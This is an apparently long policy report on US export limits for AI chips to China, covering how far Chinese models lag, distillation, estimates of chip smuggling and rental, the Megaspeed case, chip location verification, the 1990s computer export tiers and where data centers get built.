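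Chinese developers expect a loss of chips to delay their large models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. People familiar with the matter said Moonshot expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power.

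A slower release schedule would leave Moonshot further behind on average, even if each new model started no further behind than its latest one. That model was about two months behind the best public American model when its weights came out, and the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. The average lag would therefore be about five months with releases every six months, and about eight months with releases once a year.

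Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but one person told the newspaper that American computing restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model has roughly three trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.

These reports are direct evidence that overseas compute matters to two leading Chinese developers, but they come from unnamed people and describe expected delays, not actual ones. Moonshot's forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, while the November rule allows smaller rentals and lets BIS license larger ones. A company may exaggerate the harm from a new rule, but that would be a poor way to argue against this one, because it would suggest to Washington that the rule will work.

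Z.AI has also tried to make up for smaller scale with better design. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If so, a developer short of chips might have to delay its largest model but could still improve a smaller one.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a set of benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to measure how far models with published weights lag behind closed ones. For each model with published weights, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this method. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with published weights, was 177 days behind.

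The gap in hacking ability was larger. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. The best open-weight model at the time was Z.AI's GLM-5.3; Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

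Epoch AI also compares Chinese and American models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Every leading model on that index from 2023 through 2025 was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

| What is compared | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
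| Amazon Ergo and closed models | December 3, 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | Average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, general ability | Average from 2023 through 2025 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

The lag of open-weight models is only a rough guide to China's position. Chinese companies also make closed models, and one of those could be better than Kimi. Raschka notes that American companies may have reached Kimi's score earlier with models they kept private.

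The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. Developers release models in jumps, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by a pseudonymous writer in scaling01, explains that the choice of comparison can make the lag look too long or too short. Raschka uses the first American model at or above the Chinese score, which tends to make the lag look too short. The writer would rather fit smooth lines to both countries' results.

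A small difference in scores can also be mistaken for parity. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. On Raschka's measure in December, Kimi's score of 337 was 8 percent below the 368 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Neither percentage measures how much more useful the American model is, because points on a benchmark aren't equally hard to earn. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, add that every benchmark belongs to a particular era. If both models can answer nearly all the questions on an old test, it will show almost no gap.

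The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an eight-point gap would take about seven months to close. But it also found that an eight-point gap in early 2026 corresponded to a lag of only four months, so the leaders must have been improving faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues in favor of open models, estimates that the best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could, and from this it derives a lag of 4.4 months.

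### Why a small lag fits either view

Opponents of chip limits can point out that China has stayed close with much less compute, and supporters can answer that it might have caught up completely without the limits. The effect of the limits is China's current lag minus the lag it would have had without them, which nobody has observed. The limits account for all 93 days of Kimi's lag if China would otherwise have caught up, but for 13 days if it would have been 80 days behind anyway.

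A simple calculation suggests that compute alone doesn't explain the gap. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer with a seventh of a rival's compute would need about 1.8 years to reach the rival's current ability through better methods alone. Chinese developers have trailed by much less. They may devote a larger share of their chips to training, learn from American models, or use chips not counted in the national totals.

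Individual models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 119 times as many, to train Grok 4, which it released four months earlier. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi scored 145, a difference within the margin of error. At the usual rate, four months of improvement in methods would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of only 1.4. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor to eliminate the gap in computing power.

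Amazon Ergo is another reason not to treat compute as decisive. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI compute, yet Ergo, its open-weight model, is about three months behind Moonshot's. Amazon has many other uses for its chips, so its total is weak evidence of how many the Ergo team got, but the comparison shows that a company with access to plenty of compute can still make a weaker model.

None of this proves that a tighter limit would fail. Gupta and Reddie (2026) note in *The LLM Mirage* that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that complied with American export rules, so R1 does not show what a developer could do with far fewer chips. Kimi K3 is harder to interpret because Moonshot has been accused of using export-controlled Nvidia hardware and improperly extracting abilities from American models, according to Yu (2026) in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation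 at risk*. If both allegations are true, Kimi K3's small lag is partly due to ways around the limits, including smuggled or rented chips.

### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs access to the stronger model but not to the chips that trained it. An export control that applies only to hardware doesn't stop a developer in another country from collecting the answers.

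Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can save a follower much of the compute it would otherwise use for experiments, because the leader has already found out which training methods produce good answers. The follower still needs chips to train and run its model, however, and copied answers help less when it wants the model to do something no existing model can do. Distillation is therefore more useful for staying a few months behind the leader than for overtaking it.

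American developers have tried to block distillation, and the Business Times report suggests they are having some success. A person familiar with Z.AI's plans said that increasingly effective safeguards against it had helped to delay GLM-5.5. This supports the view that Chinese developers have relied partly on American models. It also makes the effect of the chip rules harder to measure, because GLM-5.5 now faces delays from both the rules and the safeguards.

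The two restrictions can reinforce each other. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what happens when a developer withholds an AI model and others look for substitutes by several routes at once. Each route has a constant rate of success per year, written λ, and the average wait is

1 ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese developer would take an average of two years to match an American model through its own training alone, and also two years through distillation alone. Each route then has a rate of 0.5 per year, so with both open the average wait is one year. A chip limit that doubled the time for its own training would raise the wait to only 16 months. If American companies also stopped distillation completely, the wait would be four years. The routes aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, because distillation also uses chips. But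 the example shows why a chip limit may have little effect while distillation remains easy and a much larger effect once distillation is stopped.

### Models that anyone can download

Published weights save even more compute, since a user doesn't have to train the model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. A company in a country with no large data centers can now download a model that would have been at the frontier at the start of September. It still has to own or rent enough chips to run the model, but a limit designed to stop frontier training won't prevent that.

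China gains less from access to open models than smaller countries do, because its own companies already publish the best ones. For criminals and small states, this access may matter more than any chip limit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. The model analysed security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. A limit set at hundreds or thousands of H100s would not prevent attacks this cheap.

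Nobody can recall a published model, and users can remove its safeguards. But Commey warns that keeping a model private may delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers. A state agency might steal the weights, distill the model or use a foreign substitute, while a small software project has fewer options. Publishing the model would then help the project more than the agency, but also help less capable criminals who couldn't get a substitute.

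Some military systems need very little compute. Gupta and Reddie describe small models that Ukrainian forces run on Nvidia boards with about a fourteenth of the power of an H200. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Limits on large clusters can't keep a rival from building such tools. But most supporters of chip limits are concerned about general-purpose models, which can write software, plan operations and help with research, and the limits could still slow the development of those models.

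### Measurements that would settle the question

Researchers could use the November 2026 rule to measure the effect of losing compute. They could record how much foreign compute each Chinese developer used before the February 2027 licensing deadline and how much it lost afterward, then compare how often the developers release models and how far behind each new model is. If Moonshot slowed down while a developer with enough chips in China kept to its schedule, the loss of compute would be a likely cause. Researchers would also need to know how much each company had depended on distillation, because American safeguards against it are improving at the same time.

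Researchers could train two copies of the same model with equal compute, giving one copy a stronger model's answers and the other only ordinary data. They could then increase the second copy's compute until it performed as well as the first. The extra compute would be the amount a developer saves through distillation, or learning from a stronger model.

Measuring how less compute affects the development of new methods requires better records of research. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers about how much compute they spend on failed experiments, including methods used after pretraining, and estimating how much compute each innovation saves. Laboratories could also give similar teams different amounts of compute for the same research problem. If a team with a fifth of the chips found nearly as many useful improvements, Barnett's conclusion would be much stronger.

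Measurements of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones should use the same method each time, include closed Chinese models, and test unreleased American models where developers allow it. They should also include how many users and automated tasks each country's chips can serve. If China's best models stayed a few months behind while its capacity to run them fell further behind, chip limits would be restricting how widely China can use AI but doing little to hold back its best models.

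## Can limits by country be enforced and kept up to date?

A chip limit can hold back Chinese developers only if it reduces the computing power they can use. Smugglers can get around it by bringing chips into China from countries where the sale was legal, and Chinese companies can rent chips that stay abroad. Researchers know more about smuggling than about rentals because smuggling leaves invoices and customs records and sometimes leads to prosecutions.

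### How many chips smugglers took to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it listed 12 alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000.

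The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters most. If the known cases really delivered *K* H100-equivalents, and investigators detect a share *d* of all smuggling, the total is

*K* ÷ *d*.

Suppose *K* is 130,000. Epoch AI's central guess for *d* is 25 percent, which makes *K*/*d* 520,000. Its range for *d* is 10 to 80 percent, and the result is 1.3 million at the low end and 163,000 at the high end. The central guess rests partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

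To estimate the total from the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, so vendors advertise and sometimes talk to reporters. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined was about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The two results are close, but they rely on some of the same press reports.

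Two earlier estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting vendors, so the agreement among their estimates of smuggling is weaker evidence than it looks. The ranges are also too wide to settle how much smuggling matters. CNAS (2025) calculated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024.

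Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list. One involves Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and the other involves servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to send such servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They allege that a pass-through company bought $2.5 billion worth of the servers, but specify only $510 million worth that reached China. In December they added another defendant, according to the department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

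Trade statistics offer a separate check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to dismiss. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told senators on December 3, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

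### The Megaspeed case

The main allegation against Megaspeed concerns missing chips. A Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most seem to be from the newer Blackwell generation. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were diverted.

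Officials have established much less. BIS opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) takes this timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The Department of Justice (2026) said it was breaking its usual silence about open cases to correct inaccurate reports.

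Singapore's police began their own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. A year later, they concluded that there was too little evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive at the time, had committed any offense connected with those declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, so they warned her and barred her from returning. This account comes from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The police are still investigating the company and six other people.

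On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which cuts it off from American semiconductors (Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies were or would become involved in diversion, but didn't claim to have proved any. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba, which owns one of the other six companies, denies that it ever diverted restricted chips.

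The case shows how hard it is for one government to track chips across borders. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, and the police wanted to know whether they had then left Malaysia. To find out, they needed records from the country that shipped the servers and from wherever the servers ended up. The police could investigate false declarations, but Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls. The United States enforces its own controls, but its agents needed Megaspeed's consent to inspect the company in June 2025.

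The investigation was also slow. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a year after BIS became suspicious, and the Entity List decision came 17 months later. Politics may be part of the reason. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the Commerce Department halted its inquiry and handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted investigators and cited the consent of a senior Commerce official. Commerce officials say the senior official didn't interfere or tell investigators to share information with Nvidia.

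### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Estimates of rented compute are much rougher. Renting usually didn't break American rules before November 2026, so there are few court records, and cloud companies don't publish lists of customers by nationality. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates the national total by adding the chips that Chinese companies can rent to the chips inside China.

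One way to estimate how much compute Chinese customers rent is to work out how much is available and then consider what share they could have. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what cloud companies set aside for American frontier developers, along with some smaller categories, leaves about 9 million for everyone else. If, for illustration, Chinese companies rented a tenth of that, they would have 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

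Counting AI compute by location gives a lower maximum for what Chinese companies could rent in third countries. Compute outside the United States and China totals about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, and European, Japanese, Gulf and other customers use much of it. Chinese companies can also rent chips in the United States, which this figure excludes.

Lost business gives another clue. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100, over three years, the $12.58 billion of cloud business that SemiAnalysis tracked as delayed or canceled since the November rule would pay for

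12.58 billion ÷ (2 × 8,760 × 3) ≈ 239,000 H100s.

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because not all of those customers were Chinese and some Chinese rentals surely continued. Still, it suggests that renting is too large to treat as a minor loophole. Epoch AI's smuggling figure doesn't include it.

### What a cap adds to enforcement

A country cap would help against smuggling partly because it requires record-keeping. To know when a country reaches its limit, BIS has to license each large shipment and keep a running total. Inspectors can use these records to see how many chips should be in the country and who bought them. Without a license requirement, officials may have to ask the manufacturers, as BIS did with Nvidia over Megaspeed, or another government, as Malaysia's trade minister did in November.

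A cap also leaves fewer chips to monitor. Suppose a country has 400 data centers with advanced chips, four of them are passing chips to smugglers, and BIS can inspect ten at random. BIS would have about a 10 percent chance of visiting at least one of the four. If the country had only 40 data centers and four were still doing so, the chance would be 70 percent. A real cap might not reduce the number of sites this much, because each site could be smaller instead. The example also assumes inspectors would recognize a problem when they saw one.

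A cap would also reduce the number of chips that could be lost in any one country. The chips allegedly missing from Megaspeed amount to more than twice the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap of 49,900 H100s. No ordinary buyer could have imported that many under the cap, although an approved company with its own quota could have.

The benefit shrinks when smugglers can use many countries. The basic caps for about 120 countries added up to about 6.0 million H100s, and smugglers would have needed 11 percent of that to reach Epoch AI's median estimate. The exemption for small orders was another gap, but apparently a minor one. Four of Epoch AI's 12 cases fit within a single buyer's yearly allowance, and together they account for less than 1 percent of the compute. Their true share is probably higher, because small cases are the easiest to miss.

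Remote access is a different problem because the chips can be where BIS expects them. An inspector can match every serial number in a Malaysian server hall while a Chinese developer uses the machines over a network. A cap alone doesn't prevent this, and to enforce a rule about users, investigators have to check contracts and ownership as well as hardware.

### Staff and inspections

BIS is a small agency for this work. In 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million, and its fewer than 600 employees handled export controls on goods including machine tools and aircraft parts. One officer stationed abroad covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. Megaspeed's reported purchases from Nvidia were worth 24 times the bureau's annual budget. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, but a worldwide licensing system would have added a lot of paperwork and inspections.

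The Trump administration points to its prosecutions. By November 2026 it had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling worth billions of dollars, as 黃 reported from the joint statement. Singapore had also charged four people and four companies by July, and it charged a fifth person and two more companies in November, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026).

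Tips from insiders would help a small staff catch more violations. An employee who repacks servers for shipment to another country knows about a transfer that may never appear on a customs form. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who tell BIS about illegal chip exports (Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026)).

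Inspections are useful only if the operator can't prepare for them. Nvidia required an inspection for one $120 million order because of its size, yet Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips as allegedly smuggled. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that visits should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be, because an operator who knows the date can arrange what the inspectors will find.

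Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If they picked 300 at random from a site's records and found all of them, they could be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the chips were missing. With 1 percent missing, the chance of finding all 300 would be only

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The calculation is the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000. Getting a trained inspector into the building without warning is the hard part, and it requires the host government's help.

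### Location verification

Location verification would let a chip report roughly where it is without a visit. In the version that lawmakers discuss most, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a secret key that no other chip has. The server measures the delay. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond and has to go both ways, so if the answer takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is no more than

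100 × *t*

kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. If the answer arrives in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometers and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster.

Location verification depends on keeping the chip's key secret and its software intact. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off, disconnected or in China, and someone has to find out which. Even a perfect system wouldn't identify the customer using the chip, so it helps against smuggling but not against remote access.

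#### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of tracking. A draft from that July let the Commerce Department choose among periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips, timed signals, or another method it approves (House Rules Committee's *DRAFT ANS FOR CHIP SECURITY ACT* (2025)). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 kept that flexibility and gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which Rehman considers much too slow.

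Supporters of chip tracking think it would allow more exports. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, argues that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and generous sales, which help smugglers. If BIS could check where the chips were, it could approve more sales and focus on the suspicious ones.

Opponents say the tracking mechanism could be a security weakness. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could expose the systems that run on the chips, including those of American allies. The risk depends on the design. A signed reply to a timing signal gives an attacker less to exploit than a feature that lets someone shut the chip down remotely.

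The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called chip-tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the mandates, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account. Foster's account is secondhand evidence of Nvidia's view, but the physics of timing signals isn't in dispute, and inspections need no new technology.

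The act was close to passing in December 2026. Senators had planned since July to attach it to the annual defense bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The House text released on December 8 would require businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026) and direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access to AI chips. Neither chamber had yet voted on the text. If the bill passes, how much it reduces smuggling will depend heavily on whether the department chooses timed signals, surprise inspections or company paperwork.

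### The computer tiers of the 1990s

The United States has sorted countries into tiers for computing power before. President Clinton announced new export limits for high-performance computers in October 1995, and the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) put them into effect in January 1996. The bureau rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

| Tier | Countries | License requirement in 1996 |
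|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and other close allies | None, whatever the speed |
| 2 | Most of Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, with South Korea and Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | About 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | Nearly all computers, with licenses rarely available |

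Officials chose these levels partly because a Stanford University study had concluded that slower machines were too common to control. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), then called the General Accounting Office, found in 1998 that the study had little evidence for this.

Sales to users covered by the lower limit became a problem almost at once. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and IBM machines reached another. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 to illegal exports. The lower limit was meant for users like these laboratories, but it worked only if the seller recognized the buyer and admitted who it was. In late 1997 Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before sending any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and requiring the Commerce Department to check each of these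 machines after delivery.

#### Five increases in three years

The limits soon fell behind ordinary business computers, and two presidents raised them five times between July 1999 and January 2002.

| Announcement | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit for civilian users (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
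| January 2001 | None, after a merger with Tier 1 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 |

The Tier 3 limit grew 27-fold in the six years after it took effect, doubling about every 15 months. Nvidia's best data-center GPUs have doubled in speed about every 17 months, so a fixed limit on AI chips would become outdated at almost the same rate. Congress also slowed the updates by making the president wait up to six months before a higher notification level took effect. The wait gave Congress time to object, but exporters had to keep filing notices for machines that officials already considered ordinary.

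Frequent updates can be careless as well as late. President Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, but GAO found in 2002 that his administration hadn't properly assessed the effect on national security. The administration had largely focused on keeping up with the market rather than on what a foreign military could do with the machines.

#### Why linked computers defeated the limits

Each limit applied to a single computer, so a buyer in a Tier 3 country could order ten 6,000-MTOPS machines, each below the 1996 civilian limit, and connect them with a network and free software. Their combined theoretical speed would be 60,000 MTOPS. The network would slow some calculations, but others divide easily into parts that the machines can do separately.

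GAO's main criticism in its December 2000 report, *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, was that the export controls couldn't work as designed because they focused on individual computers and didn't account for clusters. GAO also found MTOPS outdated as a measure of what a computer could do.

BIS kept a much looser version of the limits. It had already let most countries buy without a license, and in 2006 it replaced MTOPS with a measure that focused on the high-precision arithmetic common in scientific work. For most computers, only the controls on particular users and uses, such as weapons programs, still mattered. BIS returned to broad hardware limits in 2022, this time on AI chips for China.

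#### How far the comparison holds

Like the 1990s limits, the AI Diffusion Rule's fixed country cap was liable to become outdated as computing power grew. BIS planned annual reviews, but the 1990s tier system shows that reviews can become a series of rushed decisions to loosen limits in response to the market.

A cap could rise automatically if BIS set it as a share of the world's AI compute. If world compute grew 3.3 times a year, a cap of 49,900 H100s would rise to about 165,000 after one year and 543,000 after two. But BIS would need a reliable estimate of world compute, and inspectors would have more hardware to watch as the cap rose.

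The comparison mostly fails for clusters. The AI Diffusion Rule added up every licensed chip in a country, so ten small systems counted as much as one large system of the same total power. The November 2026 rule adds up linked data centers for the same reason. But neither rule counts chips too weak to need a license, which are the closest modern equivalent of the ordinary computers of 1999. The three million weaker Nvidia cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered are legal because each card is below the limit.

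Supply is also more concentrated than it was in the late 1990s, when companies in many countries could assemble powerful computers from standard parts. TSMC now makes almost every leading AI chip, which gives the United States much better control over the hardware than it had then, at least until Chinese factories make competitive chips in large numbers.

Limits on computing power also serve different purposes for weapons and for AI. A weapons laboratory needs a certain amount of computing power for a given simulation, and once ordinary machines can supply it, a limit on faster ones can't stop the laboratory from running that simulation. Much of the concern about AI is over which country has more compute. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute still has a tenth after everyone's chips become twice as fast, so a limit on total compute can still have some effect long after the individual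 chip has become common.

### What evidence would show a limit is working

Arrests are a poor measure of enforcement because a rise in prosecutions could mean that BIS is catching more smugglers or that there are more to catch. Random inspections would be more informative if BIS published the share of chips that inspectors couldn't find. Nvidia's reported count of chips at Megaspeed was 37 percent below the number Megaspeed had imported, but a company under suspicion isn't a fair sample of data centers in the region.

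Chip prices in China would also help show whether enforcement is improving. Resellers of smuggled chips charge about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and better enforcement should raise that markup. Beijing's refusal to admit legal imports also raises prices, so researchers would have to compare chips that both governments treat alike. Trade data could confirm the trend if the gap between China's recorded server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded server exports to China narrows, without a new gap opening for Thailand or Indonesia.

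None of these figures covers rentals, so BIS would also need reports from data centers on how much compute they provide to Chinese companies. For a limit aimed at China, the number that matters is the total computing power its developers can use, whether from chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips or rented ones. If smuggling fell by 300,000 H100-equivalents in a year and rentals rose by the same amount, BIS could report a successful crackdown while Chinese developers had as much computing power as before.

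## Where data centers and chip orders go when a country is limited

Critics of country caps often say that a cap moves AI development without stopping it. When a planned data center can't get its chips, the company can build it in another country, the buyer can order chips from another supplier (which policy analysts call backfill), or the data center can go unbuilt.

Suppose a limit keeps 100,000 H100s out of Malaysia. The American company that ordered most of them installs 70,000 in Finland instead, a Malaysian buyer gets the equivalent of 5,000 from Huawei, and the remaining plans lapse. Malaysia then has 95,000 fewer H100-equivalents than it would have had without the limit. The world may have no fewer, because while chips are scarce Nvidia can sell the 30,000 that didn't go to Finland to other buyers. The limit would have kept a frontier cluster out of Malaysia but done almost nothing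 to reduce AI development worldwide.

### The price of a year's delay

A company's next choice of country depends mostly on how soon it can switch the chips on there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concluded this from a financial model of the same data center in ten countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. The data center uses 100 megawatts, runs Nvidia GB200 chips and belongs to a large cloud company that funds it from its own profits.

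The estimate for each country includes the cost of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes, and the time until the first chips run. It assumes that the owner initially rents out each chip for $10 an hour, keeps 70 percent of the chips busy and replaces them every four years. It counts 12 years of income and a final resale value, discounted at about 6 percent a year. On these assumptions, an American data center is worth about $10 billion, and a year's delay lowers that value by roughly $550 million.

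| Change to the American data center | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |

Most of the loss from delay is the ordinary cost of waiting for money. If a project worth $10 billion starts a year late and the discount rate is 6 percent, it is worth

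10 ÷ 1.06 ≈ $9.43 billion,

which is about $570 million less. Differences in land and labor costs matter little by comparison, because chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the building cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

The United Arab Emirates ranks first, 3.5 percent above the United States, because a typical project there takes about 22 months from approval to first operation. The United States is second, at 24 months. Finland, Canada and India come next, and Germany is last, at 42 months. The order is sensitive to these times, and the United States would fall to fifth place if its projects took a year longer.

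The model is a rough guide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their timelines subjective and have moderate-to-low confidence in those outside the United States. For projects on the Indian grid, they relied mainly on two data centers built by one company. Their American figure assumes a friendly state such as Texas. They also assumed that data centers earn the same income everywhere, but a 5 percent rise in income would increase a data center's value by about 8.5 percent, more than twice the Emirates' advantage.

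### Where a blocked project would probably go

Phillips-Robins and colleagues did not model export limits, so what follows is an inference from their figures. A company that builds in the United States instead of the Emirates gives up about $350 million per 100 megawatts, about the same amount it would lose by waiting six months. If it expects to wait much longer than that for a chip license, it should build in the United States, as long as it has a site with electricity.

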